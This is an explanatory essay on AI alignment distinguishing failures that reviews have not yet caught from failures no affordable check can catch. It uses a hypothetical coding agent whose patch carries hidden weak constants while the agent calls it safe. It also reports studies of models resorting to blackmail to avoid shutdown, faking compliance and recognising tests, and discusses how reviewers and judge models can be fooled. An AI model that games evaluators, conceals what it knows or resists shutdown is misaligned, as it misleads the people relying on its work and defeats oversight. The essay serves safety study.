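# Failures nobody has observed yet and failures no affordable check can observe

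## Two kinds of hidden failure and the claim that feedback will expose them

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make artificial intelligence systems do what their developers and users intend. In most of its practical methods, a person or program judges a system's output, and training makes the system produce more of what was approved. A system trained this way can learn to do good work, but it can also learn to do work that only looks good to the judge. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Some expect ordinary experience to expose such errors long before they do serious damage. Others point to errors that experience would expose too late or not at all, because recognising them takes knowledge that the system has and the people around it lack.

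### How training on judgments rewards looking right

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding agents, first learns to predict text from an enormous body of human writing. Developers then train it further on feedback. The model answers a prompt or carries out a task, and an evaluator scores the result or picks the better of two. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make output like the preferred results more likely. When the evaluator is a person, researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The evaluator can also be a suite of automatic tests or another model.

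The training algorithm receives only a score, which reflects the work's real merit plus any mistake the evaluator made. Training therefore reinforces output that earns a good judgment without deserving it (evaluator-fooling, for short) as much as output that deserves the same judgment. It strengthens any habit that satisfies reviewers more often, whatever the reason, even if the model has no intention to deceive anyone.

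Suppose, with invented numbers, that a coding agent can work in two ways. When it works carefully, 70 percent of its patches are sound and another 5 percent are faulty but get past the reviewers. When it works for polish, with a confident summary and tidy tests of the easy cases, 50 percent are sound and 40 percent are faulty but get past. If reviewers approve every sound patch, they approve 75 percent of the careful patches and 90 percent of the polished ones. Training therefore pushes the agent towards polish, and the approval rate rises while the share of sound patches falls. If the reviewers improve enough to catch half of the faulty patches they used to approve, the approval rates become 72.5 percent for careful work and 70 percent for polished work, so training pushes the agent towards careful work instead. If better reviewing catches none of those faulty patches, training keeps pushing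 the agent towards polish.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, made the general argument in 2022 in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*. He imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers fix some bugs, but they also stop their programs from reporting errors, so the software starts to fail silently. Wentworth grants that RLHF, like the executive's scheme, probably fixes some real problems in the short run, but he argues that it makes the remaining problems harder to see. He adds that this happens even with weak models, because people systematically overlook certain mistakes and training selects for those mistakes. He also addresses the objection that large organisations have always hidden problems and humanity is still here, answering that it is hard to wipe out the species with only 20th-century means. His argument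 is by analogy, so it gives a reason to expect the effect but doesn't estimate its size.

### One patch, two faults

Suppose a payments firm asks an AI agent to speed up the server code that keeps customers logged in. The agent delivers a patch, the tests pass, and the agent reports that the change is safe. A reviewer reads the code for half an hour and agrees, so the firm installs it. The agent's report is wrong, and it can be wrong in two different ways.

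In one version, the patch has an ordinary bug, which this report calls the token bug. When a customer logs out, the server should stop accepting that customer's login token, a string of characters that proves who is making a request. With the new code, if two requests arrive within the same few milliseconds, they can bypass this step, and the server accepts a token that should no longer work. No test in the firm's suite sends two requests at once. The reviewer had the skill to find the bug, and would have found it with another hour spent tracing what happens when requests overlap.

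In the other version, called the weak constants, the server handles requests flawlessly. It needs random-looking numbers to make tokens that nobody can guess, and the agent has replaced the firm's slow generator with a faster one of its own design, which relies on a few large constants. The output passes every statistical test of randomness. However, the constants are mathematically related, and anyone who knows the relation can work out the next token from the last few. No mathematician has discovered this relation, but the model represents it internally. Even the best cryptographers the firm could hire would find no flaw in the constants. A cautious one might reject any home-made generator on principle, which would keep this patch out, but that rule would also reject sound generators, so it doesn't distinguish them from the weak one.

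A *check* is any procedure that may flag an output as faulty, such as a test run, a second reader or a month of monitoring. A check is *affordable* if it fits the budget and gives its result before the harm it is meant to prevent. The token bug is a *merely unobserved failure* because the checks in use missed it but some affordable check would catch it. The weak constants are an *unobservable failure*, an error that no affordable check can distinguish from sound work because doing so requires information that only the model has.

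Both labels apply to a particular firm at a particular time. If a mathematician publishes the relation tomorrow, a reviewer will be able to look up the weak constants. Some errors fall in between because people know how to find them but nobody will pay to do it. A bigger budget solves that problem, but it doesn't help with the weak constants as long as the knowledge stays inside the model.

If the firm asks the model, it may have no easy way to tell whether the answer is true. Wentworth illustrates this difficulty in an older example, where a medieval lord watches a stranger with better technology make gunpowder and takes it for another odd ceremony. One adviser could truthfully tell him that the powder will explode, while another could tell him that the ceremony lets one see the enemy from afar. The lord would need an enormous amount of background knowledge to judge between them, and if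 he tried the experiment himself, he would be mixing explosives by a recipe he does not understand. The problem of eliciting latent knowledge is how to train a model so that its answers would deserve belief in such a case.

### The optimists' reply

Feedback comes from use as well as from the evaluator. After patches go into use, customers complain, money goes missing, and engineers look for the cause. Around 2019, the research group AI Impacts interviewed five relatively optimistic researchers, including Paul Christiano, Rohin Shah and Robin Hanson. AI Impacts' *Takeaways from safety by default interviews* reports that relative optimism often came from the belief that advanced AI will develop gradually and that people will fix problems as they find them. *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism* (Bergal, 2019) reports that Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, put the chance that AI systems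 will be safe without additional intervention at 90 percent.

Spelled out as an argument, and given every advantage, the reply has four premises:

1. When a model fools its evaluator, bad work goes into use, and bad work leads to bad results.
2. People notice the bad results and trace them to the work that caused them. **(Unobservable failures attack this premise.)**
3. What people notice, they fix, and they fix the cause as well as the symptom.
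4. All of this happens while the stakes are still well short of catastrophic.

If the premises hold, a fooled evaluator costs money and causes embarrassment, and developers come out of it with a better evaluator.

Premise 1 is hard to dispute, because a fault that never makes anything worse is not worth worrying about. Commercial incentives support premise 3, and Freethink's *The AI vibe shift* argues that people make technology safe as they build it because otherwise nobody would use it. The doubts about premise 3 have little to do with what a check can detect. Wentworth thinks a developer may well notice some problems in advance, then train the AI until those problems are no longer easy to notice, without fixing them. Steven Byrnes points out that people could fail to use an easy technical fix even if one existed.

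Premise 4 depends on progress being gradual. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, a 2026 article on the split among researchers, quotes Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who has worked at the safety organisations FAR.AI and Redwood Research, as saying that developers "can fail at it many times and still be OK". He argues that no single new model will give anyone a decisive advantage, because new models need huge amounts of capital and improve rather slowly during training, and because progress so far has been extremely smooth. In the same article, Eliezer Yudkowsky represents those who fear that there won't be enough time to iterate.

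Premise 2 easily holds for the token bug. A customer logs out on a shared computer and finds the account still open. She complains, and an engineer reads the logs, sees two overlapping requests and repairs the code. The firm adds a test that sends requests in pairs, and the next round of training can use that test too. The failure has annoyed one customer, and the evaluator is now harder to fool.

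Suppose the generator uses the weak constants and a thief learns the relation, perhaps by getting it out of a similar model. The thief forges tokens that the server accepts. The firm notices that money is leaving accounts, but every examination of the generator finds nothing wrong, so it may spend months hunting for a stolen password list instead. If no thief turns up for years, there is nothing to notice, and other firms adopt the same fast generator in the meantime. Where harm is the first sign of trouble, the argument depends on premise 4 alone, which here requires the first theft to be small enough to survive and clear enough to learn from. That may well hold for a payment service, but assuming it for every use of every future system is a much stronger claim.

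### Who holds what

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made an early, confident version of the optimistic case in their 2023 essay "AI is easy to control", which put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 percent. As Byrnes reports in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023), they stress that developers, unlike parents or teachers, can inspect and change everything inside the mind they are shaping, and can reset a model's memory and rerun an experiment as often as they like. Their case therefore does not rely on waiting for bad results. Belrose and Pope also argue that if a model were secretly plotting murder, training would tend to remove the plot, because the circuitry behind it could be used to improve performance instead.

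If looking inside a model revealed what it knows, premise 2 would no longer depend on anyone noticing bad results. Byrnes agrees that developers can view every weight, but replies that if a model reliably outputs "apple" and someone asks why it did not output "banana", a satisfying answer might take decades of work. Being able to view the weights therefore falls well short of knowing what they mean. The argument about the murder plot does not apply to the weak constants either, because there is no plot for training to remove. The patch scores as well as a sound one would, so nothing in the feedback discourages it.

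Belrose and Pope have a second defence, which *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* quotes from their introduction. They argue that even if future systems think faster than people can directly supervise, it will be easy to instil human values in them. The critic replies that feedback training (RLHF) shapes a model into something whose outputs make graders click on the thumbs-up.

More recent optimists rely on what they have seen of current models. In November 2025, in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, Garriga-Alonso wrote that he was fairly, though not fully, convinced that present methods will be enough. He reports that models cheat on their training tasks less than he had expected and admit it when asked, and that the reasoning they write out before answering is mostly honest. According to Transformer, he quit his safety job that December because he saw no point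 in more speculative alignment work. The following month, David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, even assuming no further progress on alignment.

Shah, who now heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, also remains an optimist. In an interview Wiblin recorded for 80,000 Hours in December 2025, he said he considers catastrophic misalignment plausible but unlikely. He thinks the harder part is getting known safety work done inside a company under competing pressures.

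Most of Garriga-Alonso's observations concern whether models try to mislead people. They are good evidence about that, at least for the models he looked at, but they are much less informative about a well-meaning agent that learned to write "this change is safe" because reviewers approve of reports that include that claim.

The most detailed figures come from Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. His *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) describes how the team measures misalignment. An auditor model receives a scenario to investigate, such as an impending shutdown, and tries to draw the model under test into misbehaving. A separate judge model then scores the transcript. On this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, did much better than Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, released that May, and Opus 4.5 did better still in November.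 Models in some test scenarios had resorted to things like blackmail to avoid a shutdown, and a modest amount of training data made for this problem reduced the rate of such behavior to essentially zero.

Models might behave well because they recognise a test. Leike's team looked for this by examining models' internals, and for Opus 4.5 the team removed a dataset that had made the model much more aware of being evaluated. The resulting model was both less aware of tests and less misaligned, so Leike's best guess is that the effect of test awareness is small compared with the overall improvement. He says he can't speak for other companies' models.

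Here feedback worked as the optimists say it does. People saw bad behaviour, worked on it, and within about six months there was much less of it. But the measure comes from a judge model, so it covers only the misalignment a judge can recognise. A judge that reads the transcript in which the agent picks its weak constants will find a helpful agent doing tidy work. Leike calls the measure very imperfect and does not claim more for it. He writes that alignment is still being done "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what models produce. Once they can't, he expects the work to feel like improving a score on a test that nobody can look at or fully trust. He also reports little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed, although his team's oversight research concentrated on them for a good part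 of 2025.

His view on this point has hardly changed. In 2023, when he was at OpenAI, he and Ilya Sutskever wrote that people "won't be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than us", in a passage that MIRI's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* quotes. But his estimate of how well current models are doing has changed. He also thinks these models are now getting close to being able to take over the harder problem as automated researchers, while people can still follow their work.

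Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, starts from the same good news but draws a gloomier conclusion in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025). He thinks current models are pretty well aligned, largely because ground truth, the correct answer as established independently of the evaluator, is available. A person can read a transcript, see whether something went wrong, and work from there. This stops being reliable when a system is smarter than its overseers, since it may do things too complex for them to understand, with flaws too subtle for them to catch. Hubinger asks whether anyone has met that problem yet and answers "no, not really". Some transcripts are now so long that reviewers want a model's help to get through them, but they can still understand the contents, so in the terms used here they are dealing with token bugs.

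Hubinger takes a similar view of the deliberate misbehaviour that researchers have found. The models that faked compliance or resorted to blackmail mostly wrote their reasons down where anyone could read them, so success against them is weak evidence that developers could handle a model that conceals its reasons well. He expects developers to manage alignment if it only requires training away problems that people can easily detect. But he thinks it may still turn out to be as hard as the Apollo programme, and that the evidence so far does little to rule this out.

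The two Anthropic researchers and Garriga-Alonso mostly agree on the facts of 2025 but differ over how far one may extrapolate from them. Garriga-Alonso's answer to the worry about smarter systems is that developers can use each aligned model to help supervise and align the next one. For the weak constants, the older model must either know the relation itself or be able to follow the newer model's explanation, and whether it can depends on how large the step between the two models is. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, told Transformer that basic methods of this sort had worked better than he expected, but that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models are qualitatively very superhuman. In an interview that Reed recorded in June 2026, the founder of Resolution, a new safety nonprofit, said he thinks that the leading companies' plans could work but that nobody has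 a strong argument that they will.

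## How to tell which kind of failure you face

Whether the good results of 2025 carry over to later models depends partly on which kind of failure those models produce. Nobody can sort a fault that they have not found. But a developer can take a type of fault, perhaps one that came to light by luck or one that an engineer can imagine, and ask what the evaluator would have needed in order to catch it:

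1. Would it have been enough if someone had looked at this output?
2. Would the same reviewer have caught the fault with more time?
3. Would a reviewer with more expertise have caught it?
4. Would a later outcome have exposed it before it did the harm?
5. Was the fault too costly to find but cheap to confirm, so that a pointer from someone else would have been enough?
6. Does exposing the fault take knowledge that only the model has?

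The first question answered yes determines the kind of failure. If it is any of questions 1 to 4, the failure was merely unobserved, provided that the developer could have paid for what was missing. If it is question 5, the failure is a boundary case, and if it is question 6, the failure is unobservable. If every answer is no, the model has no information about the error either.

### Looking, time, expertise and waiting

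Suppose the payments firm's agent writes forty patches a day and the reviewer opens ten of them. One of the unopened patches writes customers' passwords into a log file that the whole staff can read. Any engineer who opened the patch would notice this within a minute, so the failure went unseen only because nobody looked.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work beyond expert understanding. In leading open-source AI projects, they found that code output rose while human review comments per line fell, and that the rate was far lower still for accounts that run many automated agents. They quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Comments per line are an imperfect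 measure of how closely people review code, since a reviewer can read a patch carefully and leave no comment.

The reviewer needed another hour to find the token bug. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a software company where reviewers' time became scarcer. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set the goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests (proposed code changes that reviewers accept) per engineer, and ten months later the company had come close. By then each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests, and a growing share of human reviews were approvals without comment. The share of changes that engineers later reverted stayed flat. Automated reviewers may have caught what people no longer had time to find, or the faults that got through may have been of a kind that doesn't lead engineers to revert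 a change.

If the overlapping requests caused trouble only because processors sometimes carry out memory operations in a different order from the one in the code, finding the problem would take expertise. A reviewer unfamiliar with this effect could study the patch for a week without finding the problem, while a specialist in concurrent programming would suspect it within an hour. Neither an extra week of review nor a specialist helps with the weak constants.

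Other faults show up only in use. If the patch leaks a little memory with every login and crashes the server after nine days, the firm can find out by installing it on one server out of fifty and waiting two weeks. This trial costs little and ends before most customers could notice a problem. A trial of the weak constants would show no problem, because their first visible effect is the harm itself.

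### Faults that are hard to find and easy to confirm

Suppose the new generator works except when the account number and the server's clock together match one value among trillions, in which case it issues a token of all zeros. The fault comes from how several calculations overflow together, so no single line of code looks wrong, and random testing would almost never hit the value. But an engineer who knew the value could confirm the fault in seconds.

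*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), the report that named the problem, describes a similar case. An attacker wants to tamper with a security camera that has a hundred software vulnerabilities, each of which a human could think of. The attacker thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and uses number 9. An observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that anyone exploited them, and concludes that the camera is working properly. The observer could easily follow the plan if the attacker explained it, and misses the attack only because they do not think to check number 9.

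How to classify such a fault depends on who or what can supply the pointer and how much that costs. An outside researcher might supply it for a bounty, or an AI critic (a model that looks for faults in other models' work) for the price of the computing time. If the firm can afford such a source, the failure is merely unobserved. If only the model that wrote the patch can provide the value, and it doesn't, the firm is no better off than it is with the weak constants.

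The weak constants are also easy to confirm. If the agent disclosed the relation between them, an engineer could use it to predict the next token and check the prediction. They are unobservable because only the agent knows the relation, so the firm can't buy the pointer from anyone else.

Even a good source of pointers can prove only that something is wrong. Arbital's *Informed oversight* illustrates this with a one-way function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. In one example, the overseer wants strings produced by running the function on an input beginning with 111. The overseer can't recognize such a string by looking at it, but the agent can prove where it came from by revealing the input. In another example, the overseer wants strings that do not come from any short input of that form. An agent that broke this rule could prove the violation by revealing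 the input, but an honest agent has no comparable proof that it complied. A comment on the page points out that in such cases a proof can show that an output is bad, but no short proof can show that one is good. A token generator is like the second example. Disclosing one relation would prove it unsound, but if the agent discloses nothing, the generator may be sound or the agent may be withholding a relation.

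### What only the model knows and what nobody knows

Christiano and colleagues then imagine an AI that attacks the camera by exploiting a fact about transistors. The attack corrupts the computer's memory under conditions that look innocent to people, through physical principles that no human understands. An observer who checked all hundred vulnerabilities would still find nothing, because this one isn't on the list.

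This can happen even when the overseer is smarter than the model, as Arbital's examples allow, because an agent may have thoughts while working that the overseer never has. For example, an agent might solve a Sudoku puzzle that has many solutions and hand over only a fragment of its answer. The overseer can solve the puzzle too, but most of its solutions won't match the fragment, so it can't tell whether the fragment belongs to a correct solution.

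With the weak constants, a truthful answer from the agent would include proof. The case is harder if the agent represents the generator as likely to be broken by some attack within a few years but has not worked out the attack, much as a strong chess player can sense that a position is lost without seeing how. A truthful warning would then give the engineers nothing to test, and they would have to decide whether to believe it.

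The model may also be unaware of an error. Suppose the agent picked its constants only because they made the generator fast, and doesn't know how they are related. Every check the firm can feasibly run still passes, so the firm can't distinguish this case from one where the agent knows. But questioning the agent could not help, because it has no knowledge to reveal. Christiano and colleagues therefore count a wrong answer as a failure to elicit knowledge only if the model understands the question, its answer is unambiguously wrong, and it knows that the answer is wrong. They think a model most likely knows this when it correctly predicts the observable consequences of an event while claiming that the event did not occur. In the generator case, the agent would predict upcoming tokens better than chance while calling them unpredictable. If it fails at such predictions, it may be ignorant or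 it may be concealing what it knows.

A firm can guard against errors nobody knows about with the defences engineers have always used, such as further research, limits on the damage one fault can do, and cautious rules like a ban on home-made generators. They also give some protection when the model has information that it does not report.

### What a clean audit rules out

A little arithmetic shows how differently the two kinds of failure respond to more review. The notation is for exposition and the numbers are invented. Let *p* be the share of patches that have a certain type of fault, and let *s* be the sensitivity of a check, the chance that it flags a patch with that fault. A review of a randomly chosen patch then makes a true detection with probability *ps*, and *n* independent reviews all fail to make one with probability (1 − *ps*)ⁿ. For a 95 percent chance of at least one true detection,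 this has to shrink to 0.05, which gives

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *ps*)

Veterinary epidemiologists use the same formula to show that a country or herd is free of a disease (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024, *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*).

Suppose 1 percent of patches have the token bug and a ninety-minute review catches it with a sensitivity of 0.8. The firm then needs about 373 reviews, or 560 hours. If the sensitivity were only 0.01, the firm would need about 30,000 reviews, which would take one person more than twenty years. Shorter reviews do not necessarily save money. If a half-hour review has a sensitivity of 0.2, the firm needs about 1,500 of them, or 750 hours, for the same assurance.

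These figures hold only if the patches are independent, but patches by one agent for one project tend to resemble each other, as cows from one herd do. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* corrects for this by multiplying the sample size by 1 + (*b* − 1)ρ, where *b* is the number of items from each group and ρ measures how alike the items in a group are. With ten patches from each project and a ρ of 0.2, the factor is 2.8, and the firm needs about 1,040 reviews instead of 373.

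Suppose the audit finds nothing. If 1 percent or more of the patches had the token bug, the audit would have had at most a 5 percent chance of finding none, so the bug probably affects less than 1 percent of patches. No sample can show that the rate is zero, so Meletis and colleagues have the investigator choose in advance a rate that the audit should be able to detect.

The same clean audit gives the firm no information about the weak constants. The formula counts true detections, which are only useful if someone can recognise them. Veterinarians usually can. Meletis and colleagues note that they follow up every positive test until they have confirmed or refuted it, which in effect removes the false alarms. The firm can do this for the token bug by sending two requests at once, but it has no such test for the weak constants. Suppose a reviewer feels uneasy about one generator in a hundred,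 whether it is sound or not, so that the sensitivity and the false-alarm rate are both 0.01. The reviewer will flag about 300 of 30,000 patches. If 1 percent of all the patches contain weak constants, about 3 of the flagged patches will be faulty, the same proportion the firm would expect if it picked 300 patches at random. The audit has very probably made a true detection, as the formula predicts, but nobody can tell which flags are correct. More reviews would only produce more flags in the same proportion.

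Bayes' rule, which gives the chance of a fault in the light of new evidence, shows what a pass is worth. If *f* is the false-alarm rate, the chance that a patch is faulty although it passed is

*p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

Take 1,000 patches, of which 100 are faulty, and a check that wrongly flags 5 percent of the sound ones:

| | Sensitivity 0.9 | Sensitivity 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
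| Faulty patches that pass | 10 | 95 |
| Sound patches that pass | 855 | 855 |
| Chance of a fault after a pass | 1.2% | 10% |
| Chance of a fault after a flag | 67% | 10% |

If a check has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05, a pass lowers the chance of a fault from 10 percent to about 1.2 percent. If the sensitivity is also 0.05, the chance stays at 10 percent whether the check passes or fails.

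To use any of this, the firm has to know what fraction of each kind of fault its reviewers catch. It can measure this for token bugs by planting some and counting how many the reviewers find. It can't do the same for weak constants, because nobody on its staff knows how to make them. So reviewers may find most of the planted bugs and still be unable to detect weak constants.

### Oversight as a matter of cost

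Scalable oversight methods let people judge work they could not judge unaided, usually with help from AI. Researchers often motivate these methods with an extremely powerful AI whose actions have subtle properties that no human can understand. In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, Shlegeris (2024) agrees that handling this case is part of the methods' value, but thinks their more central use is overseeing an AI that takes a great many actions. People could understand any one of those actions if they spent long enough on it, but they can't spend that long on each. The methods would then let people achieve a given quality of oversight with less human time.

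His main reason is that a developer has to spread its oversight over many actions. It can spend only a small fraction of the project's budget on each, which limits how subtle a fault the reviewers can catch. He also expects a lot of the risk from AI to come from early transformative models that aren't much smarter than people. He finds it implausible that a dangerous action by such a model would escape detection if the project's whole budget went into examining it, but very plausible that it would escape a review on the practical budget for a single action.

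Overseeing an action in this sense requires less ability than performing it. A reply in the post's comments gives the example of an AI that submits a pull request. The reviewer can read the code, the tests and the full record of what the AI did. They have to judge how good the change is and whether it adds a vulnerability, but they don't have to know what the best possible change would have been.

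On this view, a developer has to choose between many cheap judgments and a few expensive ones. Shlegeris suggests that if larger models learn from fewer examples, it may become best to train them on far fewer and far more careful judgments than developers use now. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, used his framing to measure the trade-off. In their invented currency, a correct label cost one dollar and a label from a small, error-prone model cost ten cents. They trained a larger model on different mixtures of the two, using five tasks with two possible answers each. Buying only cheap labels worked best with 64 dollars or less, buying only correct labels worked best with 1,024 dollars or more, and a mixture worked best in between. In a separate test, 256 correct examples brought out most of what a model with 70 billion parameters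 knew, while even 1,024 did not reliably do so for a model with 8 billion. This gives some support to Shlegeris's guess that larger models may need fewer examples.

Mallen and Belrose give the example of training a model to report whether complex software has security vulnerabilities, which is close to what the payments firm needs. But in their experiments they assume that correct labels can be bought. This is true for the token bug, which an engineer can label correctly in about ninety minutes. For the weak constants, the firm can't buy a label that is better than a guess.

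Shlegeris concedes that his distinction stops mattering for sufficiently subtle actions. Overseeing some of them would cost more than the project's whole budget, and for those he sees no difference between "we can't afford to oversee it" and never being able to oversee it. It is still unclear how many dangerous actions are that subtle. He expects early transformative models to take few of them, but he offers no measurement to support this. His judgment is about models near human level, and it becomes less reassuring as models improve.

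### How the boundary moves

The cost of checking for a failure can change quickly. In April 2026, Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* described the use of AI models to search the Firefox browser for security holes. Until then, Mozilla had relied partly on fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of odd inputs but reaches some parts of the code poorly. Elite researchers could find more by reasoning through the code, but there were too few of them. An earlier Claude model had led to fixes for 22 security-sensitive bugs. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview then identified 271 vulnerabilities, which Mozilla fixed in a single release.

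Mozilla reports that an elite human researcher could have found every bug it had seen. The bugs had stayed hidden because expert time was scarce, and finding them became practical once a model could do equivalent work. Mozilla takes this as a sign that future models won't find vulnerabilities that humans can't understand, because people design software like Firefox so that people can reason about it. The evidence for this prediction is weaker, since engineers can fix and count only the bugs they manage to confirm.

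Confirming a failure also takes work. In Anthropic's account of its work on Firefox, Claude found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser while three researchers validated and reported the first vulnerability. Mozilla then encouraged the researchers to submit everything in bulk without validating each finding. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026), a study of GitHub's Copilot reviewer, found that after projects adopted the tool, their maintainers reviewed about 14 percent more comments per pull request and 10 percent more pull requests. A tool can therefore make faults easier to find while adding work for the people who deal with them.

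*The End of Code Review* (2026) concludes that human review can't keep pace, and proposes that an independent agent review what the first agent writes. People would step in only when the reviewing agent is uncertain or a change exceeds a set risk threshold. The reviewing agent can examine the code at length, often with expertise. It helps with the weak constants only if it knows the relation and reports it, so the firm would need a reason to trust the agent when it reports no problem.

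Which kind of failure you face also depends on your deadline. Shlegeris distinguishes oversight that yields too few judgments for the money from oversight whose judgments arrive too late. The two-week trial that exposes the memory leak is practical if the firm can wait. If attackers are already exploiting the old code and the patch has to go live tonight, the trial no longer helps, even though the leak is just as well understood. Mozilla warns that AI-written codebases may begin to surpass human comprehension. If that happens, a bug that a specialist finds in an hour today might take a month to find.

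Since so much depends on prices and dates, one could place every fault on a single scale of cost. Given enough mathematicians and a few centuries, someone would presumably discover the relation between the weak constants. Christiano and colleagues don't rely on absolute impossibility either. They want a method that needs only slightly more computation than training the model without it, and they worry that an AI able to teach people everything the model knows might take far more computation to train than the model itself. They compare a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold, with a model that could also explain why they fold that way.

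The distinction is therefore one of degree, but it still matters when deciding how to spend money on checks. For the token bug, another hour raises the reviewer's sensitivity from 0.2 to 0.8. For the weak constants, sensitivity after half an hour is no higher than the false-alarm rate, and a year's work by the best cryptographers would not change that. If the firm treats the weak constants as a token bug that costs more to find, it will hire more reviewers, and their approval will not change the chance of a fault.

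## Spending more on review, and what training against review leaves behind

To catch more token bugs, the payments firm can open more patches, give its reviewers more time, or hire reviewers who know more. The benefit is hard to measure, because nobody can count the bugs a reviewer missed until somebody else finds them. AI benchmarks have recently provided some counts of missed errors. A benchmark is a set of problems with an answer key or a suite of tests. Developers use it to compare models and treat the key as ground truth. In 2026 several organisations rechecked benchmark keys and found many errors that earlier reviews had missed.

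### Errors in the answer key

The research group Epoch AI built FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, with the help of more than 60 mathematicians, and experts reviewed every problem. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) announced the benchmark in *FrontierMath* and reported that second reviews of a random subsample had found errors in about 1 problem in 20. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that Epoch believed most of the flags were correct. A month later, after people had gone through the problems, Epoch released a new version. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the update addressed errors in 42 percent of the 350 problems, with 135 corrected and 12 removed.

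The audit formula from the previous section helps explain how a random sample could be so far off. A review makes a true detection with probability *ps*, the fault rate times the reviewer's sensitivity. If 42 percent of the problems in the 2024 subsample had errors and the second reviewers found errors in 5 percent, their sensitivity was about 0.05 / 0.42, or 0.12. The estimate is rough because Epoch added problems after 2024 and may have applied a stricter standard in 2026. But even if the true rate in 2024 was half as high, the second reviewers missed about three errors in four. A random sample can be representative and still give far too low an error rate if reviewers miss most of the errors.

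Software benchmarks have had similar trouble. SWE-bench gives a model a problem report from a real open-source project and runs hidden tests on the code the model writes. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these tasks, three engineers to a task, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because the company's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team verified any issue they raised. They found material flaws in 82 tasks, which is 59.4 percent of those reviewed and about 16 percent of the 500. The most common flaw was a test that required one particular implementation. One test, for example, required a function called get_annotation, a name that does not appear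 in the task description. Because OpenAI chose tasks that a model had trouble with and did not re-audit the rest, 59.4 percent is not an estimate for the whole benchmark.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains why. An automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 tasks as suspicious. AI agents with access to the code investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final judgment, identifying 200 tasks (27.4 percent of the benchmark) as broken. Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged task and identified 249 as broken (34.1 percent). OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken. It adds that such flaws used to be costly or impractical to find at scale, and that models have made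 them easier to detect.

When a test accepts faulty work, it rewards a model in training for the fault. A test that rejects sound work makes the model look worse than it is, but people eventually notice that a good model keeps failing. OpenAI chose the 138 tasks because a model had failed them, so that audit was likely to find tests that were too strict and unlikely to find lenient ones. The later audit did look for lenient tests, which let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4 percent of the benchmark and the AI reviewers in only 4.1 percent, the largest gap between them on any type of flaw. If the engineers were right, the AI reviewers were weakest on the type of flaw that a model in training is most likely to learn to exploit.

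A high score on a flawed benchmark is also hard to interpret. The best model passed 80.3 percent of SWE-Bench Pro, or about 587 tasks, but by the agents' count only 531 tasks were sound, so at least 56 passes were on broken tasks. The score doesn't show whether the model guessed an unstated requirement, remembered the original fix, or got an incomplete fix past a lenient test. OpenAI could sometimes tell how a model had passed on the older benchmark, where GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible as written. In one, the model's written reasoning contained information from a project's release notes about a parameter that the tests required but the task never clearly specified.

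The people who maintain a benchmark can also miss errors when they look for them. BIRD is a benchmark on which models turn plain-language questions into database queries. *SALUS* (2026), a study of automated auditing, reviewed 200 randomly chosen BIRD tasks by hand and confirmed errors in 68. BIRD's maintainers did their own manual review and published an update in November 2025. The update changed 21 of the 68 faulty tasks, so at least 47 still had errors.

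All of these errors were merely unobserved failures, since a later review that somebody was willing to fund found them. They were not cases of evaluator-fooling, because people made them and nobody had trained those people to get errors past a reviewer. But the reviews came late. Developers had been quoting FrontierMath scores for about nineteen months before the correction. In several of the successful audits, auditors also had help deciding where to look, either from an AI reviewer's flags or from the tasks that a strong model kept failing.

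### Time without expertise

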